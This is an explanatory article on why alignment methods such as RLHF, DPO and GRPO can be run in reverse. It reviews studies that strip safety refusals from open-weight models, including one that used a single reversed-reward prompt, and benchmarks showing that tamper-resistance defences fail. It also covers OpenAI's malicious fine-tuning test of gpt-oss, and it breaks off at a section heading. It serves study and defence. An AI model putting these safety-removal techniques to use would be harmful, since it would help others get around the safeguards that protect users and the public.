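# How alignment training methods are reused to build adversarial AI systems

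## How preference training works and why it has no built-in direction

After the first and longest stage of training, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them further before release so that they answer questions, stay civil and decline to help with serious crimes. This is called alignment training. Much of it relies on preference training, a family of methods in which a model learns from comparisons or scores to favour some answers over others. These methods move a model towards whatever target the trainer chooses, so researchers, companies and governments have also used them to remove a model's refusals, build models that attack other models, make a model more persuasive, or make it follow a political line.

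### From predicting text to refusing requests

In pre-training, the first stage, a developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The model also learns grammar, facts and some capacity for reasoning. But Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this objective puts statistical likelihood ahead of factual correctness and safety. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a purely pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then continued with scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3,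 which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gave the name and the dates of his presidency and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers token by token, with no comparison between answers and no reward. This is in effect more pre-training, on a much smaller collection of questions and good replies. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, needed only about 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert. Each example shows the model one acceptable reply but doesn't indicate which of two plausible replies is better, or which kind to avoid. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that models with no training beyond this stage may still give answers that users find unhelpful, untruthful or unsafe.

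Refusal training uses the same methods for dangerous requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which supervised fine-tuning sets a baseline and preference training then refines it. Too much weight on harmlessness makes the model refuse innocent questions, while too much on helpfulness may lead it to give unsafe details. Refusal is therefore a tendency that training has put into the parameters at a certain strength, not a separate mechanism protecting them.

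That last point matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone with enough computing power can train these models further, including with the kinds of training that produced the refusals. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters, and users send in questions and get answers back.

### Comparisons, rewards and a penalty

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

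In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied an early version of preference training to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They showed paid labellers four continuations of a passage and asked them to choose the best one, because people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. For a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model that human judges preferred to the original 86 per cent of the time. Later work has mostly shown labellers two answers at a time.

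From these choices the trainer fits a reward model. This is a language model whose output is a single number, r(x, y), standing for how much people want answer y to prompt x. The usual assumption comes from Bradley and Terry's statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

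Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5; a difference of one gives about 0.73, and a difference of two about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Since only differences count, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

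The language model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training only to maximize the score tends to go wrong, because the reward model approximates human judgement and is reliable only on text similar to its training data. The language model can end up producing incoherent text that happens to score well.

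So the trainer subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The quantity to maximize is the average, over the answers that the model itself produces, of

r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) )

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and q(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a small one lets it change more to increase its reward.

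This problem has an exact solution. It was known before, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made it the foundation of a new method:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The trained probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to its reference probability, q(y | x), times exp(r(x, y) / β), where r(x, y) is the reward. The exponential factor is one when the reward is zero, greater than one when the reward is positive, and less than one when it is negative. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one.

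To prove the formula, Lambert divides the objective by −β, which turns the maximization into a minimization, and regroups the terms. The result is the divergence between the model and the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the model. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is the right-hand side of the formula.

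If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the trained model does too, whatever the reward, so this kind of training only reweights what a model can already produce. In practice, almost no string of words has a probability of exactly zero, but a very improbable one needs a very large reward to become likely. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

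### Two shorter routes: DPO and GRPO

One cannot simply read the trained model off the formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could conceivably write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Bradley and Terry's formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What is left expresses the probability of a human choice in terms of p and q, with no reward model anywhere. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, it minimizes

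loss = −log σ( β log( p(a | x) / q(a | x) ) − β log( p(b | x) / q(b | x) ) )

Each step of DPO training pushes the probability of a up and that of b down, and pushes harder when the model currently has the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF on models of up to six billion parameters. Lambert, with three more years of evidence, puts it slightly behind reinforcement learning. DPO remains in wide use because it takes less computing power and much less engineering. A trainer needs a set of comparisons and a fairly ordinary fine-tuning set-up.

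Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) still uses reinforcement learning but needs less memory. The older standard algorithm trains an additional network, often about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists GRPO among several newer methods that save memory by doing without this network. GRPO, which came out of work on mathematical reasoning, has the model write a group of answers to one prompt and scores each of them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average relative to the spread of scores in the group. The penalty for moving away from the reference model applies as before.

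The scores can come from a reward model, from another language model acting as a grader, or from a program that checks a sum or runs code. Training against such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now uses a growing share of the computing power that goes into the most advanced models, and RLHF in the original sense is one stage among many.

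### Turning the target round

None of these formulas contains a term for whether an answer is good. In RLHF, r is a number that reflects somebody's choices. In DPO, a and b are labels that somebody gave to two pieces of text, and GRPO averages whatever scores it receives. If a developer multiplies every reward by −1, or swaps the labels in every pair, each method runs as before but trains the model towards the opposite goal. The penalty doesn't supply a direction either, because it resists any movement away from the reference model.

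For example, suppose a model can answer a customer's question in a polite, plain or rude tone, and the reference model uses these tones with probabilities 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The trainer sets the rewards to +1, 0 and −1, and β to 0.5. Dividing the rewards by β gives +2, 0 and −2, and exponentiating those gives factors of about 7.39, 1 and 0.14. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives about 2.22, 0.30 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 2.57, gives new probabilities of 0.86 for polite, 0.12 for plain and 0.02 for rude.

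| Tone | Reference model | Reward | After training | Reversed at equal strength | Reversed at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.30 | +1 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Rude | 0.40 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The best model is still rude once in fifty times because of the penalty. A model that was always polite would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 0.60, for a net 0.40. The model in the table gets an average reward of 0.84 and a penalty of 0.37, for a net 0.47.

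If someone else then takes the polite model as the new reference and trains it with the signs of the rewards reversed, each factor is the inverse of the earlier one, and the probabilities return exactly to their starting values of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Doubling the reversed rewards to −2, 0 and +2, or halving β instead, gives about 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The model is now rude about 90% of the time, compared with 40% before any training.

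The second trainer would have got the same figures as those in the last column by applying the reversed reward once, at single strength, to the original model. The first trainer's work therefore made the second trainer do one extra round of training at the same strength, but it did not prevent the second trainer from getting rude answers.

While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write cheerfully, a programming error accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language while it pursued the worst possible score. The human judgements used in training were sound, but because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep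 at the time and found what they called "maximally bad output" when the run had finished.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately reversed a reward model's preferences to test how fragile such models are. They started with a publicly available model that scored sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 of their test pairs, then trained it further on medical comparisons that labelled the harmful answer as preferred. Afterwards it scored the harmful answer higher in 87.6 per cent of the test pairs, most of which had nothing to do with medicine. As a control, they trained the original model to favour the politer of two sound answers, and it scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5 per cent of the pairs. The training procedure was the same in both runs, and the content of the labels made the difference. The reversed model lost only about five points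 out of 84 on a standard test of reward models, so someone who downloaded it and checked just that overall score could easily miss the problem.

Like preference training, representation engineering has no built-in direction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that this technique, which directly alters a model's internal activity, can make a model either more or less helpful and honest.

### Where practice departs from the example

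The three-tone model is much simpler than a real one, and real training reaches the optimum only roughly. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. DPO has a further peculiarity, which Lambert calls preference displacement. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one more. The probability of other answers then rises, possibly including answers that nobody compared. In the example, a trainer who pushed the model away from rudeness might find that it had become evasive instead of polite.

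The result also depends on the data, which are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among four continuations for sentiment, they agreed with their labellers only 38 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call flipped preferences "ubiquitous" in human feedback and propose a version of DPO that allows for them. Reward models add errors of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer, such as wordiness, had a correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people.

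A model can learn such shortcuts thoroughly. In another experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a model trained to summarize news articles copied whole sentences from the article 98 per cent of the time. Labellers still preferred its summaries to those written by people, perhaps because checking for copying is a quick way to check for accuracy. Training reinforces whatever behaviour the data reward, which may differ from what the trainer intended. This applies to malicious and well-meaning trainers alike, and there is no reason to suppose that a malicious trainer's data are cleaner.

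Finally, training can be easier in one direction than in the other. The formula is symmetrical, but some traits are harder to train out of a real network than others. Puri and Prakash's reversed medical comparisons, which nearly inverted a reward model, had uneven effects when they were used to train language models with DPO. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmful answer the higher likelihood in 24.8 per cent of test pairs before training and 66.8 per cent after, while Qwen3 8B moved only from 22.5 to 30.0 per cent. When the researchers put open-ended questions to the DPO-trained models, none of the 800 replies counted as misaligned.

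*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives a second example, using models trained to have two preferences, one for cheese and one for America. After further reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, with no reward opposing either preference, the models still showed the preference for cheese in at least 90 per cent of cases, but the preference for America in anywhere from 19 to 89 per cent, depending on the model and the reward. Experiments on refusals have likewise found that removing them and restoring them take different amounts of effort. The formula shows that reversal is possible in principle, but the effort required has to be measured.

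### Dual use and three kinds of adversary

Knowledge or technology is dual use when the same thing serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physics is the stock example, and Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite it when they apply the term to alignment methods, which they call "purpose-agnostic tools". Their argument starts from a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Whoever picks the intentions and values, they reason, determines whether the system protects people or oppresses them. They do not want alignment research to stop; they want the people who do it to reckon with deliberate misuse. (Safety researchers also speak of dual-use requests, such as a question about toxins that a student and a poisoner might both ask. There the answer has two uses. Ball and Hackemann are concerned with the training method.)

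The mathematics supports the narrow claim that preference training has no built-in direction. It does not establish how much an adversary gains from these methods, because that depends on what the adversary already has, which varies considerably.

Outsiders who retrain a model may start from an open-weight model they have downloaded or a closed one that its developer lets customers fine-tune. They can choose the reward or the labels but not the reference model, and they have to counteract whatever its developer trained into it, usually with modest computing power. Ball and Hackemann largely leave this group aside, arguing that such people lack resources and reach. This seems right for censorship, their subject, since a censor needs an audience of millions, but it is less convincing for dangerous knowledge, where a single capable user may be enough.

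A developer or a state that controls training is in a far stronger position. Developers select the pre-training text, recruit and instruct the labellers, write the guidelines and set the rewards, so they choose both q and r in the formula. A state can compel them to make these choices in a particular way. Neither has an earlier safeguard to undo, and the public receives the resulting model as the ordinary product.

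Red-teaming is attacking a system on behalf of its developer or a researcher to find weaknesses before someone else does. A tester may train one model to break another's defences, or train a model to be as dangerous as possible in order to learn how bad the worst case would be. If the model leaked, it could be just as useful to an outsider, and so might a sufficiently detailed account of how the tester made it.

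## Removing refusals with the methods that taught them

Safety removal means training a model further until it answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. Researchers have known since 2023 that training a model to imitate a few harmful answers may be enough. Three studies from 2026 show how preference training compares with imitation, how little data training with a reversed reward needs, and how well existing defences work.

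### Six methods used in both directions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used the same six methods to remove the safety training from four open-weight chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and then to try to restore it. Four were kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the best known being low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The other two were DPO and the related odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines imitation and comparison in one loss and has no reference model. All six train a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leave the original parameters unchanged. For comparison, the researchers also ran supervised fine-tuning on every parameter.

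To remove refusals, the researchers assembled 390 unsafe questions, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal. The supervised methods trained models to imitate the unsafe answer, while the preference methods trained them to favour it over the refusal, which is ordinary safety training with the labels swapped. The researchers then put 1,900 other unsafe questions to each model and had three automatic classifiers vote on whether each reply was unsafe. They measured ability with four standard benchmarks covering factual knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and physical common sense.

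| Unsafe replies (per cent) | Before removal | LoRA | Supervised, all parameters | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 74 | 74 | 41 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 78 | 79 | 60 | 77 |
| GLM-4 9B | 25 | 75 | 80 | 43 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9 | 51 | 23 | 80 |
| Average | 29 | 59 | 71 | 42 | 75 |

ORPO had the highest average score, but only because of its score on Gemma 2, the model with the strongest safeguards. On the other three models, ORPO averaged 74 per cent, compared with 76 for LoRA and 78 for full supervised fine-tuning. With LoRA, just thirteen examples, one for each category of harm, sharply raised the scores of every model except Gemma 2.

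Zhang and colleagues assess DPO inconsistently as a removal method. In their main findings, they place it in a second tier with three of the supervised methods, but in their experiment with datasets of different sizes, they call it "largely ineffective". The second assessment fits their figures better. An appendix gives the second tier's average scores as 0.48 to 0.59, while DPO averaged 0.42. That was only 13 points above the untouched models, compared with 47 points for ORPO. Gemma 2 is a partial exception, because DPO brought it to 23 per cent, about twice what any of the four supervised adapter methods achieved but far below ORPO's 80.

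Average ability was 74.66 before removal, 75.69 after DPO, 73.61 after ORPO and 68.50 after LoRA. The researchers suggest that removal may sometimes restore abilities that safety training had suppressed, but DPO's gain is weak support for this. Nearly all of it comes from the mathematics benchmark, where every score is a multiple of 1/64, which is consistent with each model answering 64 questions. If so, the gain there is ten more correct answers across four models. DPO also had less opportunity to do damage because it changed the models' behaviour so little. LoRA's loss was partly due to formatting, since more than a fifth of Llama 3.1's answers on the reading benchmark did not follow the layout required for grading.

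To restore safety, the researchers switched the labels back to favor safe answers and trained on two public collections of comparisons. They tested this only on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. DPO had been weak at removing safety but was the strongest method for restoring it on Llama 3.1, except when LoRA or its close variant had been used to remove it. DPO also noticeably reduced that model's ability. Gemma 2 had little safety to restore unless ORPO had been used to remove it. Further safety training with LoRA, its variant or ORPO made the versions that had resisted removal less safe than before.

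The choice of data mattered as much as the method. The larger collection, with 19 categories of harm, worked well. With the smaller, ten-category collection, a first round of restoration by ORPO cut Llama 3.1's share of unsafe replies only from 74 to 63 per cent.

### Why a symmetric objective gives lopsided results

In the example of the polite, plain and rude model, reversing the rewards at equal strength returned the model exactly to its starting point. That calculation assumes that the second trainer uses the exact opposite of the first trainer's rewards and that training reaches its optimum. Neither assumption holds here, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have the developer's comparisons, and a short training run stops well before any optimum.

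Zhang and colleagues point out that the two jobs also involve different kinds of data. In removal, the rejected answers are refusals, which all sound much alike and differ plainly from the preferred answers. The signal is strong and uniform, so imitation works well. Publicly available safety data are more varied. The preferred answer is often just the more harmless of two, and a model that imitates such answers word for word tends to pick up their surface style. DPO trains the model only on which of the two is better, and this seems to carry over more readily to new questions.

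The losses differ as well. With preferred answer a and rejected answer b, ORPO minimizes

loss = −log p(a | x) − λ log σ( log( odds(a | x) / odds(b | x) ) )

where the odds of an answer are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning. DPO has no such term, so nothing in its loss requires the preferred answer to become likely.

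Suppose that the unsafe answer and the refusal both start out improbable, as almost any particular long text is, and that a training step makes the unsafe answer ten times less likely and the refusal a hundred times less likely. The gap between their log probabilities widens by log 10, or about 2.3, so DPO's loss falls even though the model has become less likely to give either answer. In ORPO, the first term rises by 2.3, while the second falls by less than 2.3 times λ, so the total loss rises if λ is no greater than one. ORPO therefore has to make the unsafe answer more likely as well as make the refusal less likely.

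This is the preference displacement that Lambert describes, and Zhang and colleagues found signs of it inside Gemma 2. They looked at which words each layer favoured as the model began to answer one unsafe question. In the original model, the later layers settled on words of apology. After DPO, the apology gave way to hesitation but not to a harmful answer. After ORPO, the later layers favoured words from a harmful answer. This result fits the scores, but because it comes from a single question, it is an illustration rather than a test.

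DPO was weak at removing refusals but did best at restoring them. Its penalty for leaving the reference model doesn't easily explain the difference, because that penalty should also have held it back in restoration, where the reference model was the unsafe one. A simpler explanation may be that the settings suited restoration better than removal. The researchers mostly used default settings and didn't search for the best ones for each method, so a more persistent attacker might remove refusals more effectively with DPO than they did.

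One of their experiments comes close to the symmetrical ideal. They used ORPO to remove and restore Llama 3.1's safety over five rounds, with the same 390 comparisons of their own throughout and the labels swapped each time. This restored safety better than either public collection did, but not to its original level. Each removal left the model slightly less unsafe than the previous removal had, and each restoration left it slightly less safe than the previous restoration had, until both results stabilized. The model's ability also declined modestly.

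The asymmetry shows that the best method depends on the data and the starting model, and that training leaves traces that later training doesn't fully erase. It does not show that networks are inherently easier to corrupt than to repair. A more serious imbalance is practical, because a company that restores a model's safety repairs only its own copy, and anyone with an altered copy can keep using it.

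### A reversed reward and a single request

ORPO and supervised fine-tuning need examples of harmful answers, but reinforcement learning doesn't because the model writes the answers itself. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to fifteen open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters from six families. A second language model scored each model's answers to a harmful request, giving higher scores to answers that complied than to refusals. The usual penalty kept each model close to its original, safe version.

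The researchers, all at Microsoft, first trained on a collection of harmful requests, then kept halving the collection until one request was left. It was a fairly mild request about misinformation that didn't mention violence or crime. It was also unlabelled, meaning it had no example answer.

The effect spread far beyond misinformation. Before training on the single request, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 13 per cent of the requests in a benchmark covering 44 categories of harm, and with none in 25 of them. Afterwards it complied with 93 per cent overall and at least 60 per cent in every category. Gemma 2 9B, which had withstood all four supervised adapter methods in the study by Zhang and colleagues, rose from 11 to 84 per cent compliance on the same benchmark.

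The result suggests that much of refusal is a single shared tendency. If a model learned to refuse each kind of harm separately, unlearning one refusal shouldn't affect the others. The result also fits the idea that preference training only reweights what a model can already produce, since one request was enough to shift the balance between giving knowledge from pre-training and withholding it.

To look for this shared tendency, Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. After the training, its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the 100 requests were rated lower. The training therefore changed more than the habit of refusing, although a rating is also an output and may not reflect what the model represents internally.

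The second test used directions in Gemma 2's internal activity that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When the researchers removed the original model's directions, its refusals on 42 requests fell from 100 to 29 per cent. When they instead removed the corresponding directions taken from the retrained model, refusals fell only to 62 per cent. The two sets overlap but are not the same, so the retraining seems to have partly changed how the model produces refusals.

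Image generators behaved differently from language models. The researchers rewarded a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion for producing unsafe sexual pictures. The share of unsafe pictures in that category rose from 56 to nearly 90 per cent, but violent and disturbing pictures increased less, and less consistently. They suggest that a language model's refusals conceal abilities it already has, while an image model may never have learned some of the unsafe concepts, and reweighting can't add them.

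The effect on the models' abilities depended on the version of the method. After training on the full collection of requests, most models stayed within a few per cent of their original scores, though three of the four Ministral models lost 11 points or more in school mathematics. Training on the single request did more damage. Seven of the fifteen models lost ten points or more on a test of following instructions, and one of them, a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek's R1, dropped from 58.6 to 25.0. Qwen3 14B fell from 92.1 to 70.6 in mathematics. The averages don't show these losses, partly because some models improved on other tests.

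Russinovich and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the rate of harmful compliance by the share of ability retained. GRPO scored 81 per cent with the full collection and 79 per cent with the single request. Two earlier techniques, which edit a model's parameters directly instead of training it, scored 69 and 58 per cent, though the second was tested on fewer models. The comparison did not include supervised fine-tuning.

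In its plain-language account, Microsoft writes that alignment can be more fragile than developers assume once somebody trains the model again, and it advises teams that adapt a model to test its safety along with its abilities. It says it is "not arguing that today's alignment strategies are ineffective", and that in many real deployments they meaningfully reduce harmful output. The researchers withheld their code but may share it with other researchers on request.

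### Testing the defences

Both of these studies attacked models as their developers had released them. Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, a property called tamper resistance. Their claims have been hard to compare because nearly every group chose its own attacks and measures. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review according to which papers often report that their proposed defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers have found that the best withstand several hundred.

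TamperBench tests every model against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text to see whether this accidentally weakens its safety. Three use supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers: one changes all the parameters, one uses LoRA, and one trains in French. Another three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with the kind of wording people use to get around a model's refusals. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its parameters.

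For each model and each kind of training, Hossain and colleagues tried forty configurations and kept the most harmful one in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

None of the 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, resisted tampering. Each scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, and the undefended models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all parameters and 0.81 with LoRA. Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised the scores, but by less.

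Some undefended models held up slightly better than others. Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version, which had no instruction or safety training. In the Llama family, the instruction-trained models were more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied. The smallest models looked resistant because their answers were vaguer and less convincing. The base versions of Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B refused at nearly the same rate, but the smaller one scored 0.76 and the larger one 0.84.

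Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened and released. The best of these used TAR (tampering attack resistance), which repeatedly simulates an adversary fine-tuning the model on harmful data during safety training, and adjusts the parameters so that the model would still be safe afterwards. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 and raised the refusal rate after malicious tampering from 10 to 38 per cent. But even before tampering, the hardened model scored only about 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended one. Part of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24 per cent, so most of the loss was real.

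Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to Qwen3 8B and two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with instruction training and one without.

| Defence | How it works | Result under full-strength tampering |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Rehearses attacks during safety training | Average score fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, with no effect on the other two |
| Booster | Trains the model so that a step of harmful training achieves little | Within 0.04 of the undefended model |
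| CRL | Bunches harmful requests together internally, so that the model cannot answer them in detail | Within 0.04 of the undefended model |
| RSN-Tune | Retrains only the units that respond to harmful requests | Within 0.04 of the undefended model |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Within 0.04 of the undefended model |
| CTRL | Rewrites training text into a more predictable form | Average score of at least 0.70, with most ability lost on Llama |
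| T-Vaccine | Disturbs safety-related layers during safety training | Average score of at least 0.70, with most ability lost on Llama |

The entries for Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD refer to the instruction-trained Llama and Qwen3. CTRL itself may not have caused the loss of ability seen with it, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of text caused a similar loss.

The defences work better against weaker attacks. Several were designed for an adversary who adds a few harmful examples to otherwise harmless data. Hossain and colleagues simulated this with a short training run in which only a small share of the examples were harmful, and tuned two of the defences against it. Booster then cut the score of Qwen3 8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and that of the base Llama from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength LoRA training, neither defence kept any of the three models below 0.82.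 These methods may therefore help against accidents and weak attacks, but someone who has the parameters and can train entirely on harmful data will get past them.

### Whether preference methods beat imitation

Of the three studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues compares supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Supervised fine-tuning did as well as ORPO, or better, on most models. DPO did much worse. Zhang and colleagues did not test RLHF, because of its cost. None of the nine kinds of tampering in the benchmark uses preference training, and the Microsoft study has no supervised fine-tuning to compare with GRPO.

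Harmful reinforcement learning may damage a model's safety more than harmful supervised fine-tuning does, while preserving the model's abilities. *Bait* (2026) reports that several concurrent studies agree on both points. *Token Buncher* (2025) cites early experiments in which reinforcement learning got past defences designed against supervised fine-tuning. Both papers propose defences against harmful reinforcement learning, which is an incentive to stress the threat, but there is also a reason to expect these results. A model that learns from its own answers has no outside text to imitate, so its general habits of writing and reasoning are less likely to change.

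Preference training mostly makes safety removal work on more models and with less data. ORPO and GRPO both overcame Gemma 2's refusals, which supervised fine-tuning through an adapter barely reduced, and GRPO needed no harmful examples. For most ordinary open-weight models of this size, supervised fine-tuning would have been enough to remove the refusals.

### Model size, hosted models and useful harm

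Most of these models are small, and the little evidence on larger ones suggests that they retain their safety training no better, and possibly worse. Hossain and colleagues ran a few of their attacks on two larger models. After harmful LoRA training, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B. Under jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen3 models scored about the same. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest open-weight models are bigger still. Training those takes more computing power, which will deter some people, but nothing in these results suggests that size by itself protects a model.

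Hosted models are easier to protect, because an outsider can train them only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one. The provider can screen the training data, mix in safety examples, test the finished model and withdraw it. Researchers have disguised harmful data well enough to pass the screening, but a provider can still limit how much gets through, and the weakened attack suggests that defences such as Booster could help in that case. Zhang and colleagues left commercial models out for legal reasons, and neither of the other studies tampered with a hosted model, so the three studies do not measure failure rates for the chatbots that most people use. *Token Buncher* points out that as open-weight models approach the abilities of the best closed ones, a well-resourced adversary can train one locally instead of using a fine-tuning service.

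The most substantial objection to the scores is that an automatic judge can label an answer unsafe even if it wouldn't help anyone do harm. Classifier error is the smaller problem, and Zhang and colleagues agreed with their classifiers on 84 per cent of the 200 replies they checked by hand. The larger problem is that many test questions concern things like insults, or legal and financial advice, where the answer is undesirable but hardly dangerous, and that a model can comply with a serious request and still write nonsense.

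The same gpt-oss-20b that complied with 93 per cent of requests after training on one prompt scored only 46 out of 100 on a stricter benchmark that also considers how specific and convincing an answer is. It had scored almost zero before training, so the change is large, but the compliance figure alone exaggerates it. When Hossain and colleagues let the attack maximize harmfulness regardless of ability, Qwen3 8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 per cent, which is why they introduced their limit on lost ability.

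Even with that limit, a convincing answer may be wrong, and a model's general knowledge is a poor guide to whether it could help someone make a weapon. The three studies show that refusals are easy to remove. Measuring how dangerous a model is without them, and how much more dangerous further training could make it, requires testing its capability in the relevant fields, as OpenAI did with the gpt-oss models before releasing them.

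## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals leaves it with only the abilities it already had. If it never learned to spot the mistake in a laboratory procedure, it just becomes willing to give a wrong answer. Training it on tasks in a dangerous field, however, may add ability.

The formula for preference training only reweights answers that the model can already produce, but this can still increase the model's practical ability by making rare successes common. Suppose that a model solves a certain puzzle once in 200 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is about 6 per cent. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to one attempt in four, that chance becomes 97 per cent. Further training can also teach a model facts missing from its original training text, or give it practice with tools.

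### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will modify the model. OpenAI would be unable to revoke access or add safeguards once people had downloaded the parameters, so before release its researchers fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

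OpenAI first removed gpt-oss's safety behavior with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, again with reinforcement learning. The biology training used specialist questions, which the model answered with the help of a web browser. The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles about breaking into deliberately vulnerable software.

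Both fields come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for tracking severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, which the researchers left out because they thought the model was far from "High" in that field and a little more training would make hardly any difference.

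The imagined adversary has technical skill, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

### Scores against experts, o3 and other open models

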